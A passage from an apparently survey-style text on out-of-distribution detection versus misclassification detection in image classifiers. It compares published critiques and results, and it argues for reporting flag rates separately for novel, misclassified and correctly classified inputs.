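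The two critiques disagree about whether a detector should flag ambiguous in-distribution images. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures containing several objects make networks uncertain, and that uncertainty scores separate these pictures from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They count this as a failure because the pictures are in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues consider it right to flag such a picture whenever the network's label is wrong.

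*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) provides further evidence that a detector's alarms need not reflect what the network has learned. It applied detectors to networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any images, so the AUROC should be about 0.5, but the detectors could still pick out certain kinds of corrupted image.

Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and warn against training networks to be uncertain about everything unusual. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but lowered accuracy on distorted images of known classes by more than 10%.

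Newer work supports treating OOD detection and mistake detection as separate abilities. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 models. Some detectors were close to chance at separating correct from wrong predictions on familiar images, but could still separate OOD images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified. A test based only on familiar images would make these detectors look useless. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at finding mistakes.

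### Combining both kinds of mistake in one test

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for judging the whole system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues also favour judging monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions. But they want researchers to test every type of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch mistakes of one type and miss those of another.

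A single detection rate for all mistakes hides such differences and depends on the mix of images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the combined monitor of Hashemi and colleagues caught 39% of traffic signs and 21.7% of mistakes on familiar images. If the classifier is right on 90% of familiar images and half of the test images are traffic signs, the monitor catches 37% of all mistakes. If only one image in 1,000 is a traffic sign, it catches 22%. If papers reported the share of images flagged separately for novel images, misclassified familiar images and correctly classified familiar images, readers could calculate the result for either goal and any mix of images.
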